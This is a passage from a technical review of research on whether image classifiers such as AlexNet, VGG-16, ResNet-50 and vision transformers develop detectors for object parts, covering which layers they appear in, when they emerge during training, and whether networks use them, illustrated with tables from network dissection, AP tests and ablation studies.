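|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP of boxes | Object classes, then object boxes | Training photographs, cropped to one object | A combination of units | 34 of 105 |
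| Naming by people | Same network | The ten strongest crops in each class | One unit | 59 of 105, plus 29 not on the list |
| Network dissection (2020) | Scene classes | Whole scenes not used in training | One unit, which receives only one label | 22 of 1,452 |

The differences between the lists of parts are enough to make the totals incomparable. The 2020 result is only 1.5% of its list, but most of that list consists of halves of objects, and there is little reason to expect a network to have a separate unit for each half. The list that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used inflates the total, because it counts the same kind of part once for each object. Of the 27 parts with individual scores, ten pass, but merging labels as in the 2017 version of network dissection would reduce these to six: body, head, torso, leg, wheel and hair.

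The count also depends on the labelling rule. In network dissection, each unit counts only towards its best match. If a unit matches "bed" slightly better than "pillow", then "pillow" counts only if it is another unit's best match. In the AP test, one unit can count towards any number of parts, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that some units work well for the wheels of both cars and bicycles. The 34 parts therefore don't correspond to 34 separate detectors.

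Training on scenes would by itself lower the 2020 count, since the AlexNet trained on scenes had a lower mean AP for parts than the AlexNets trained on objects.

The comparison of 51 objects with 22 parts is safer, because both figures come from the same units and the same test. But the lists of objects and parts differ in kind. The 51 objects are 15% of the 335 on the list, and many parts are so small that a unit firing on 1% of all pixels can barely overlap with them. The best support for the result comes from the study by Zhou and colleagues, which used a different method. People in that study also assigned far more units of a scene classifier to objects (114) than to parts (16). Object detectors therefore seem likely to outnumber part detectors in a network trained on scenes, but neither study shows that this holds for a network trained on objects.

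### Larger and newer classifiers

Classifiers developed after AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014) are far more accurate. It is hard to say whether they also detect more parts, because most later studies count something other than parts.

Zhou and colleagues counted the different concepts that matched units in the last convolutional layer of five network designs. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. These counts include objects, textures and colours as well as parts, and they partly reflect layer size, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. VGG matched the most concepts per unit.

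To test the effect of size directly, Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-like network from 256 to 768 units. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but it had many more distinct detectors. Increasing the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. They suggest that the network may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that additional concepts would not have helped it classify scenes.

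They also found that three AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the count was not specific to one training run. But greater accuracy did not guarantee more detectors. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5% but the number of detectors fell considerably.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested a wider range of classifiers, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine networks. They found no practical advantage for larger networks or larger training sets. Units in the newest designs were, if anything, harder to predict than those in GoogLeNet, although the newer networks classified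 images much more accurately.

This is evidence about how understandable a typical unit is, but it doesn't show how many parts a network detects. A network with ten times as many units could have ten times as many part detectors even if its average unit were no easier to understand.

One recent comparison separates parts from whole objects, at least for animals. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) labelled the units of two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. The more extensively trained version had more units for animals and fewer for animal parts. If this held generally, better training would replace some part detectors with whole-animal detectors. But the study compared only two networks, and the labels come from the images that activate each unit most. The software crops these images to the relevant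 region and uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to find the closest label. The labels therefore have the same weakness as the naming test.

The choice of labelling method can also affect comparisons between networks. Yan and colleagues applied network dissection and CLIP-Dissect to ResNet-50 and two newer designs, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt. CLIP-Dissect gave a greater variety of labels than network dissection for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but not for ConvNeXt. CLIP-Dissect also labelled one unit "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles" depending on how many images Yan and colleagues used, from 100 to 50,000.

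ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and exchanges information between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a much larger labelling effort, in which researchers labelled about 6,600 latents from three vision transformers by hand. The latents, used instead of the networks' own units, come from sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. One latent consistently responds to the foreheads of various animals, so part detectors do occur in these networks. However, the labels provide no separate count of parts, because the category for objects covers the sky, dogs and dogs' noses alike.

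## Why do some parts get detectors, and does the network use them?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found detectors for 34 parts, including a horse's torso and a bicycle's wheels, but none for a horse's ears or a bicycle's saddle. They suggest that a network learns parts only as far as its task requires them. On this view, a network develops a wheel unit because wheels help distinguish bicycles from other objects, while saddles help too little for a saddle unit to develop.

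If this is right, more useful parts should have better detectors, and training on a different task should produce different detectors. The network should also do worse when researchers remove the detectors.

### Size and usefulness

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how useful a part is to the network by setting the part's pixels to zero in every photograph that contained it. They defined the part's usefulness as the average drop in the network's score for the correct object class.

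Even similar objects can depend on different parts for recognition. Doors and wheels matter most for cars, but windows matter most for buses. The torso is very useful for recognising horses and cows, but less so for cats and dogs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. Some parts are often out of view, such as the wheels of buses and the bodies of pets photographed in close-up. Others vary too much in appearance, as dogs' torsos do between breeds.

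They then compared usefulness with the average precision (AP) of the best combination of layer 5 units for each of the 105 parts. The correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line and 0 that they have no linear relationship. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because a part's size relative to its object had a correlation of 0.7 with AP and 0.87 with usefulness. Blacking out a horse's torso removes much of the horse, so the score would fall a lot even if torsos were no more informative than any other region of that size.

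These three figures are enough to estimate how usefulness and AP are related among parts of equal size. The standard formula for a partial correlation gives

(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87) ÷ √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12

When size is held constant, usefulness predicts almost nothing about AP, though rounding in the published correlations means the remaining correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.25. Size still has a correlation of about 0.36 with AP when usefulness is held constant. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues write that their evaluation turns the assumed link between usefulness and emergence into a fact, but size could explain most of that link.

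Both measurements have flaws that affect this comparison. Blacking out a part leaves its outline visible, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge. A bicycle with two black discs still looks like a bicycle, so the test may understate how useful wheels are. The AP test favours large parts, which inflates the correlation between size and AP. Holding size constant may also hide some of a part's real usefulness, because a large part can give the network more evidence.

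Some of the correlation may also exist because the network relies on parts it has learned to detect, rather than because it learns to detect useful parts. The test measures how much the trained network depends on a part, not how much the part could help with the task. A network that never learned to detect horses' ears will be affected little when the ears disappear, however informative they are.

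The exceptions are better evidence because size can't explain them. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads each cover only around 20% of their object but have an AP of around 60, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report that all three are very useful for recognition. Wheels are the only bicycle part they found useful. These parts might be both informative and easy to detect because their appearance is consistent. Wheels, for example, look much alike from one bicycle to the next.

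### A different task

Comparing networks trained on different tasks avoids confusing cause with effect, because researchers choose the task before any detectors exist. At layer 5, the AlexNets had a mean AP of 24.2 after training on object detection, 23.2 on object classification and 18.1 on scenes, which is the order the hypothesis predicts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that a scene classifier can use the background, such as the water and sky at a beach, so it has less need for the parts of any one object.

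The gap is mostly in the later layers. The scene network was 1.6 points behind the object detector at layer 3 and 6.1 points behind at layer 5. This makes sense because later layers are closer to the output and should depend more on the task.

However, some of the scene network's low score may come from unfamiliar images rather than its task. Only the object detector had trained on the test photographs, and cropping makes them more like ImageNet's photographs than like whole scenes.

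Even when a task rewards part detectors, a network needs enough examples to learn them. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained a fourth AlexNet to detect objects, starting from random weights instead of first training it on ImageNet. Its final task was the same as that of the network that scored 24.2, but it scored only 18.2, about the same as the scene network. They attribute this to the small size of the object-detection dataset.

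Using network dissection, Zhou and colleagues found more distinct detectors in networks trained on scenes than in networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. This seems to be the opposite result, but the two findings are compatible because the count included every kind of concept, and the detectors in a scene classifier are mostly for whole objects, which make up scenes. A task that rewards object detectors can therefore produce more detectors in total but worse part detectors.

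Counting distinct concepts probably adds to the difference, because ten units that all match "dog" count once. ImageNet's classes include over a hundred dog breeds, so training on it favors having many units for dogs. When Zhou and colleagues further trained a scene-trained network on ImageNet, several units turned into dog detectors, and the number of distinct object detectors slowly fell.

This kind of retraining is the most direct test of the task's effect, because the same units can be compared before and after the task changes. In a network retrained from ImageNet to scenes, one unit switched from matching white dogs to matching waterfalls. Two other dog units came to match horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as "pasture" and "corral". But 139 of the 256 units kept their original concept, as did 135 of 256 in a network retrained from scenes to ImageNet.

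Of the 117 units that changed in the first network, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. Only 8 showed no clear similarity. The units' previous concepts therefore limited which new ones they could easily match. A unit may match a concept partly because doing so helped with an earlier task. Zhou and colleagues mostly describe examples involving objects, so it is uncertain whether part units change in the same way.

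They also mention that a network trained to restore colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, and take this as a sign that units represent what the task requires. This is weak evidence, because the network's grey input contained no colour to detect.

### Removing the units

Even if a task produces part detectors, the network might not use them. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ablated (switched off) each of the 256 units in layer 5 in turn and measured the average drop in the score for each of the 16 object classes. A unit counted as important for a class if the drop was more than twice the standard deviation across all the units.

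On average, 9 of the 256 units were important for a class. Across all classes, 105 units were important for at least one, so the classes share few of them. If the drops followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 6 units would pass this threshold, so an average of 9 is not remarkable in itself.

Removing whole groups of units gives stronger evidence. The network's average score for the correct class was 69.2. Removing the important units for a class, about 9 of them, cut the score by 48.6, while removing the other 247 or so cut it by 28.8. Per unit, the important ones had roughly 46 times as much effect. The two drops add up to more than the original score, which shows that the groups don't contribute independently.

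Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then looked up what people had said about these units in the naming test:

| What the unit responds to in photographs of the class | All units | Important units |
|---|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part | 10% | 30% |
| No common theme | 78% | 18% |

Part units are almost six times as common among the important units as among all units. The most important units for bicycles fire on the wheels, and those for cats fire mostly on parts of the head. Those for horses fire mostly on the body and legs, and very few fire on the head.

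Some of this difference comes from the naming test, which is unlikely to find a theme for units that hardly respond to a class. Such units also can't affect the class score much, so they add to the "no common theme" row for all units but not for important ones. Comparing only units that respond strongly to the class would be fairer and would probably show a smaller difference.

The same figures also show that many part units have little effect on their own. An average class has about 18 part units, but only about 4 of them are important. Removing any one of the other 14 makes no clear difference. The network may still use them, because there are roughly three units for each part, and the other two may compensate when one is missing. Most of the important units are not part detectors. Many respond to arbitrary patches, such as the bottom of a wheel.

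In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on a scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They ranked the units by importance using the training photographs, then measured the effect of removing them on different photographs, so that units could not look important merely by chance. The four most important units for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5% but hardly changed accuracy over all 365 classes.

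The average over all classes was similar. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. That loss isn't directly comparable with the much larger 28.8-point loss in the AlexNet test, which measured class scores, because a class score can drop a long way without changing the network's answer.

Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched human concepts better than units important to one class or none. They didn't separate parts from objects in this analysis, so the result supports the general claim that networks use concept-like units, but not a specific claim about parts.

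### From windows and wheels to a car

Ablation shows that a unit matters but not how later layers use it. Researchers can study how by examining the weights between units, as *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did for InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet.

A unit's filter has a small grid of weights for each unit in the previous layer, with one weight per relative position. The grid therefore encodes both whether a part should be present and where.

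One unit in the middle-to-late layers detects cars, with weights that favour windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom. Suppose the weights for windows are +1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, and the weights for wheels are the reverse. A window above a wheel adds 2 to the unit's total, while a wheel above a window subtracts 2. The unit therefore fires for an upright car but not for an upside-down one.

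In a more elaborate example, the network has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads over three layers, and each group suppresses the other. A later unit responds to both. Some units in between detect a head with a neck and respond only if the head is on the correct side. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

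These examples show that a classifier can combine parts according to their arrangement, but not how often this happens. Olah and colleagues chose them as illustrations and call their general claims speculative. They point out that such an account can be tested by editing the weights and predicting the result, but they report no such test for the car or dog-head units. They also don't measure how much the car unit contributes to the network's final answer.

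That contribution would be hard to trace, because the next layer has no separate car unit and spreads the information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units and causes little confusion, because the network seldom has to distinguish cars from dogs within the same image region. Removing a "dog" unit could therefore also lower the score for a car.

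### Does the arrangement matter?

A classifier could also use wheels and windows regardless of where they are in the image. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a network designed to work this way. It scores each small square patch separately for every class, then averages the scores. An image of five loose wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

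BagNet's five best guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs when it used patches 33 pixels wide. With patches only 17 pixels wide, it matched AlexNet. A network can therefore classify ImageNet photographs fairly well without any information about how the patches are arranged, so training on ImageNet only weakly encourages it to learn their arrangement.

Ordinary classifiers share some of BagNet's reliance on local patterns. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that preserved local patterns but destroyed the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images hard to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also covered patches of a photograph separately and together. In VGG-16, patches more than 30 pixels apart had almost independent effects on the class score, as they would in BagNet. Deeper and more accurate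 networks showed more interaction between distant patches.

This is evidence against networks using the arrangement of parts, but they could still use the parts themselves. The patches that BagNet found most informative include flamingos' beaks, and eyes and legs are important for animals in general. A 33-pixel patch can't fit a whole wheel that fills much of the photograph, but it can fit a section of the rim or a small part such as an eye. A network that counts such pieces still benefits from detecting them.

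Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks mostly recognise textures. The common view, as they describe it, is that networks combine edges into wheels and car windows, and these into cars. They made 1,280 images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

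They then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The network's design was the same, so the preference for texture came from the training images. This strongly supports the idea that networks learn whatever helps them do their task, although it concerns shape and texture in general, not particular parts.

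The experiment is less clear about parts, because "texture" included more than surface patterns. For manufactured objects, the texture images often showed many copies of the same thing, such as rows of bottles. A network that detected the necks of bottles could have given the "texture" answer.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection and adds two others. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more weight, and people answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time instead of using images in which two kinds conflicted. They smoothed away texture while preserving edges, or cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. The table shows the percentage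 of original accuracy that remained.

| | Texture smoothed | Squares shuffled, 3-by-3 grid | Squares shuffled, 6-by-6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 |
| Vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

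Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. The images are 224 pixels wide, and the squares are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one, so many parts would still be recognisable after the coarse shuffle but would be cut up by the fine one. The basic ResNet-50 did well on the coarse shuffle and badly on the fine one, as one would expect from a network that needs intact parts but relies little on their arrangement.

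Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which could explain the result. Only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches would fit inside a single 37-pixel square, so even BagNet, which ignores arrangement, would receive mostly damaged patches. This may be why the fine shuffle harmed ResNet-50 much more than the smoother scrambling harmed VGG-16. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such edges could affect the results, and that modern training methods may resemble the shuffling and so prepare a network for it. By their measure, the smoothing also removed only about half of the texture.

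A second recent test avoids the shuffled-photograph problem by using images that look natural in both arrangements. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures for *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, but one arrangement shows, for example, a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly from nine options, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

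The study tested 86 networks. BagNet with 33-pixel patches scored 5.5%, which suggests that patterns at the joins between pieces are not enough to solve the task. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and a vision transformer trained on class labels scored 23.6%. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, scored 61.1%, and SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, scored 77.8%. The best networks came close to human performance.

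Training on images with random painting styles greatly raised the share of shape answers in the earlier experiment, but it had little or no effect on this score. A network can therefore prefer shape to texture and still be poor at using the arrangement of an object's pieces.

Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2 does it. When they limited attention, the mechanism that passes information between patches, to patches at most two steps apart in the middle layers, the score dropped sharply. When they blocked attention between nearby patches and allowed it between distant ones, the score hardly changed. These results fit the idea that the network compares distant regions of an animal. However, the pieces are arbitrary squares, and Doshi and colleagues say their test does not directly examine how networks build objects from parts.

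SigLIP and the vision transformer trained on labels have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, at 75.0% and 76.4%, but SigLIP's score for arrangement is more than three times as high. A network can evidently learn to classify ImageNet photographs well without becoming good at using the arrangement of parts. A wheel detector may therefore help a classifier whether or not the network checks that the wheels are under the car.

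## In which layers and when in training do part detectors appear?

Most part detectors in image classifiers are in the later layers, and the first ones appear early in training. But some small parts have their best detectors in an early or middle layer, and some units change what they respond to during training.

### Layer by layer

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues applied their average precision (AP) test to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. For the best combinations of units, mean AP over the 105 parts was 9.6 in layer 1, then 14.4, 19.1, 21.1 and 24.2 in layers 2 to 5. The number of units can't explain why layer 5 does best, because layer 5 has 256 units, while layers 3 and 4 have 384 each.

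Combining units also helps more in later layers. The best combinations beat the best single units by 0.6 points in layer 1 and 5.2 points in layer 5. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers have several units for different appearances of the same part.

The averages hide large differences between parts. This table gives the AP of the best combination in each layer:

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
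|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.6 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.9 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Horse leg | 6.5 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Cat ear | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Cow tail | 0.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

Wheel detection improves most between layers 1 and 2, and detection of people's heads improves most between layers 2 and 3. A curved piece of rim may be enough to locate a wheel, while a head probably requires a more complicated pattern. Cats' eyes score highest in layer 2, at 12.0, perhaps because an eye is a small dark circle that fits a small receptive field. Even that score is poor, so no layer detects eyes well.

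Of the 27 parts with individual scores, 20 have their highest AP in layer 5, three score equally high in layers 4 and 5, and four peak earlier. The number of parts that pass the cut-off of 30 rises from 3 in layer 1 to 5 in layer 2, 7 in layers 3 and 4, and 10 in layer 5.

In VGG-16, mean AP was 12.9 at the end of the third of five convolutional blocks, 21.5 at the end of the fourth and 26.1 at the end of the fifth. The third block ends at the network's seventh convolutional layer, yet its score is well below the 19.1 of AlexNet's third layer. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that part detectors can emerge at later layers when a network has more of them.

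Receptive fields offer a simpler explanation. VGG-16's filters are only 3 entries wide, so its fields grow slowly. Applying the same calculation as for AlexNet, with VGG-16's 2-by-2 pooling, gives these widths:

| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 11 | 9.6 |
| VGG-16, layer 7 | 40 | 12.9 |
| AlexNet, layer 2 | 51 | 14.4 |
| VGG-16, layer 10 | 92 | 21.5 |
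| AlexNet, layer 3 | 99 | 19.1 |
| AlexNet, layer 4 | 131 | 21.1 |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | 163 | 24.2 |
| VGG-16, layer 13 | 196 | 26.1 |

Mean AP rises almost steadily with the width of the receptive field, even though the table mixes two networks. This width therefore predicts part detection better than the number of layers does.

A wide receptive field lets a unit respond to a whole part, but the network also needs a task that rewards this. The AlexNet trained on scenes has the same receptive fields, yet its mean AP barely changes over layers 3 to 5 (17.5, 17.6 and 18.1).

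### Do parts come before wholes?

Part detectors should appear in earlier layers than object detectors, for two reasons. A part is smaller than its object, so it fits inside the smaller receptive fields of earlier layers. Networks may also build object detectors from part detectors. For example, the car unit that Olah and colleagues described combines window and wheel detectors from the previous layer.

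Neither reason guarantees this order. A distant car can take up fewer pixels than a wheel in a close-up, and a network could recognise a zebra by its stripes without detecting its legs.

The evidence from people's descriptions of units is mixed. In the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, the share of units that crowd workers assigned to object parts peaked around layer 4 in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In their later study of an AlexNet trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues counted the units with a valid human description in each layer:

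| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |

Layers 4 and 5 have nearly the same number of part units, but layer 5 has fewer units overall. Part units rise from 3.4% of all units in layer 3 to 4.4% in layer 4 and 6.3% in layer 5. Object units rise from 28% to 33% to 45% over the same layers, so there is no sign that part units peak in an earlier layer than object units.

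Object units appear even in layer 2, which has no part units. These early object units are less convincing than later ones. Raters accepted 68% of the human descriptions for them, compared with 90% in layer 5, and a layer 2 unit typically depends on a region only about 37 pixels wide.

Bau and colleagues found the expected order in their VGG-16 scene classifier. Units in its eleventh convolutional layer, conv5_1, matched 25 part concepts and 28 object concepts. Two layers later, in conv5_3, the numbers were 22 and 51. Parts therefore peaked two layers before objects. (In an image generator from the same study, the most matches occurred in the middle of the network.)

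The increase in objects is substantial, but the decrease in parts, from 25 to 22, is too small to be strong evidence of a change. Three concepts can disappear from the count if a few units fall just below the IoU cut-off of 0.04. If counts like these varied randomly between training runs, a difference of about 7 would be common, since √(25 + 22) ≈ 6.9. Bau and colleagues' part classes are also mostly halves of objects, and their reference labels for parts are inaccurate.

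The labelling rule alone could produce a decrease in part detectors, because each unit receives only its best-matching label. Suppose a unit in conv5_1 matches "pillow" slightly better than "bed", and a similar unit in conv5_3 responds to more of the bed. The second unit would count as an object detector even if it responded to pillows as strongly as the first did.

The safest conclusion is that the number of part detectors levels off in the last layers of this network while the number of object detectors keeps increasing. This is compatible with the AP results, in which part detection improves up to the last layer, because in that test parts don't compete with whole objects for a unit's label.

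### Transformers follow a similar order

Vision transformers make it possible to separate the effect of depth from that of receptive fields. Their attention can combine information from the whole image in the first layer, so the design allows even early units to respond to large objects.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label units in four 12-layer vision transformers. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, showed the same general pattern.

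Early layers also matched fewer different concepts than late layers (under 100, about half as many) because many units shared a label. In one transformer, 19 units in the first layer had the label "green".

Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several layers of processing even when each layer has access to the whole image. If so, small receptive fields are only part of the reason that complex detectors appear late in convolutional networks. But the study has no separate category for parts, so it can't show whether wheel detectors appear before car detectors. Its labels also share the naming test's weakness of depending on the images that activate each unit most strongly.

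*VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a 24-layer CLIP transformer, though it examines latents from sparse autoencoders instead of units. Early latents respond to colours and simple textures, middle ones to objects, and deep ones to whole scenes. This paper too has no separate category for parts.

### The first detectors

Zhou and colleagues saved copies of a scene-trained AlexNet during training and applied network dissection to layer 5 of each copy. Part and object detectors began to appear at about 10,000 iterations, about 3% of the way through the standard training run of 300,000. With 256 images per iteration, the network had by then made slightly more than one pass through its 2.4 million training photographs.

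Some units were faster. One began to match snowy mountains by iteration 2,446, after about a quarter of a pass through the photographs.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes similarly early development in a network that learns to match images with text. At 1% of training, just after the first pass through the data, the features it examines already responded to both images and words for the same concept. Some later switched to a completely different concept.

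Harder features tend to appear later. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each feature is a weighted mixture of units in the last layer before the class scores. For each layer *ℓ*, they measured how much a simple linear model could learn about the feature's value from that layer's activations. If *I*(*ℓ*) is this amount and the network has *n* layers, the feature's complexity is

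*K* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*ℓ*)

Suppose *I*(*ℓ*) is 1 when the linear model predicts the feature perfectly and 0 when it learns nothing. In a five-layer network, a colour readable from every layer has a complexity of 0, and an ear readable only from the last two layers has a complexity of 0.6.

The simplest features included sky, sea and straight lines. The most complex, which require the most processing, included ears, whiskers and insects' legs. Fel and colleagues based these descriptions on 30 groups of related features, and call this part of their work exploratory.

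They then used the same kind of score across training epochs (passes through the training data) to measure how early each feature became readable. Complex features generally became readable later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between the two scores. The tendency is clear but loose, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. The test is also based on each feature's final form, so it could miss a cruder early version of, say, an ear detector.

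### Do textures turn into parts?

Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that layer 5 units in their AlexNet became texture or material detectors before they became part or object detectors. A unit following that sequence would, for example, respond first to fur and later to a furry part, such as a paw.

Even so, some units changed what they detected. Zhou and colleagues followed six units individually, two of which first matched roads. One later became a car detector and the other an aeroplane detector.

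These findings are compatible because the first concerns changes between categories, and roads, cars and aeroplanes all belong to the same category, objects. The changes also make visual sense, since cars are usually on roads and runways look like roads. Both units may have first responded broadly to tarmac and its surroundings, then narrowed to the vehicles with further training.

The result doesn't rule out an earlier texture stage. Network dissection labels a unit only if its IoU passes 0.04, so it could miss a weak response to fur in a unit that later became a paw detector.

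*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of units that seem to progress from simple patterns to parts during training. One unit in InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, responded first to dark backgrounds, then to circles resembling dark eyes, and finally to heads with a dark eye. A unit in VGG-16 responded first to orange circles and later to hands.

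The hand unit mattered for the class "bow tie". In more than 70% of ImageNet's photographs for that class, a person is wearing the bow tie, so hands, necks and faces are useful evidence. Park and colleagues estimated that the unit's change increased the "bow tie" score for 92% of the photographs in the class. To check such estimates, they restored groups of units to their earlier activations. Accuracy fell most when they reversed the changes that their method had ranked most important.

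Park and colleagues chose these examples because they were important for a class, and they describe each unit by the image patches that activate it most strongly. The examples show that a unit can change from detecting a pattern to detecting a part, but not how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues' result suggests that part detectors don't usually develop this way, at least in the last convolutional layer of one scene classifier.

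### When the task changes

In the retraining experiments described earlier, Zhou and colleagues found that just over half of the units kept their concept and most of the others switched to a similar-looking one.

A unit can match other concepts as it changes from one concept to another. The unit that changed from white dogs to waterfalls matched "white" and then "crystalline", a texture, in between. Zhou and colleagues had not observed units moving between categories in this way during the first round of training. This probably happened because the unit already responded to white, textured regions and continued to do so as its response to dogs weakened.

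A part detector can also become an object detector. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a scene network on ImageNet, one unit switched from detecting hair to detecting dogs early in the retraining. Since dogs are covered in hair, the switch may have required little adjustment.

The number of detectors doesn't always change steadily during training. When a network trained on ImageNet was retrained on scenes, the number of distinct object detectors fell at first and then rose. A count taken partway through retraining could therefore be misleading about the final network.

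It is hard to say how many of these changes the new task caused. Some units might have changed labels even if training had continued on the old task, especially those whose two best matches had nearly equal scores. A network trained for longer on its original task would be a useful comparison.

Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three vision transformers to identify either 200 species of bird or 8 types of blood cell. In both cases, the late layers encoded fewer distinct concepts after retraining. Colour and texture concepts became more common in the networks trained on blood cells, which makes sense because cell types differ mainly in colour and shape.

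The bird task seems more likely to produce part detectors, because telling similar species apart requires attention to details such as beaks and wings. Colours became more common, but the category that includes animals grew only slightly on average. CLIP accounted for much of this growth, while the other two transformers hardly changed. The study had no category for parts, so it can't show whether general bird units became beak or wing units.

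### Training conditions

The way a network is trained also affects its detectors, even when the task and design stay the same. Dropout, a common technique, switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet without dropout, accuracy fell only from 50.0% to 49.2%, but layer 5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. They don't describe a separate effect on part detectors.

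Park and colleagues removed dropout from VGG-16 to make it overfit, or fit its training photographs too closely to do well on new ones. Its accuracy on the training photographs rose quickly, but the concepts its units detected changed more slowly than in a normally trained VGG-16. A network can apparently memorise photographs without much change in what its units detect.

Training can also destroy detectors. Park and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with a learning rate of 0.05 instead of the recommended 0.01, so its weights changed more at each step. Its accuracy collapsed, and almost all units in the last convolutional layer came to respond to image backgrounds. Another 40 epochs of training did not restore the variety of concepts the units had responded to. InceptionV3 recovered from a similar drop in accuracy, perhaps because its units still responded to many different concepts when its accuracy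 was lowest.

AlexNet lost many detectors when Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation. They suggest that rescaling each layer's values makes it easier for a network to mix concepts across units. If so, the network may still have the same information about parts but fewer individual units that each match one.

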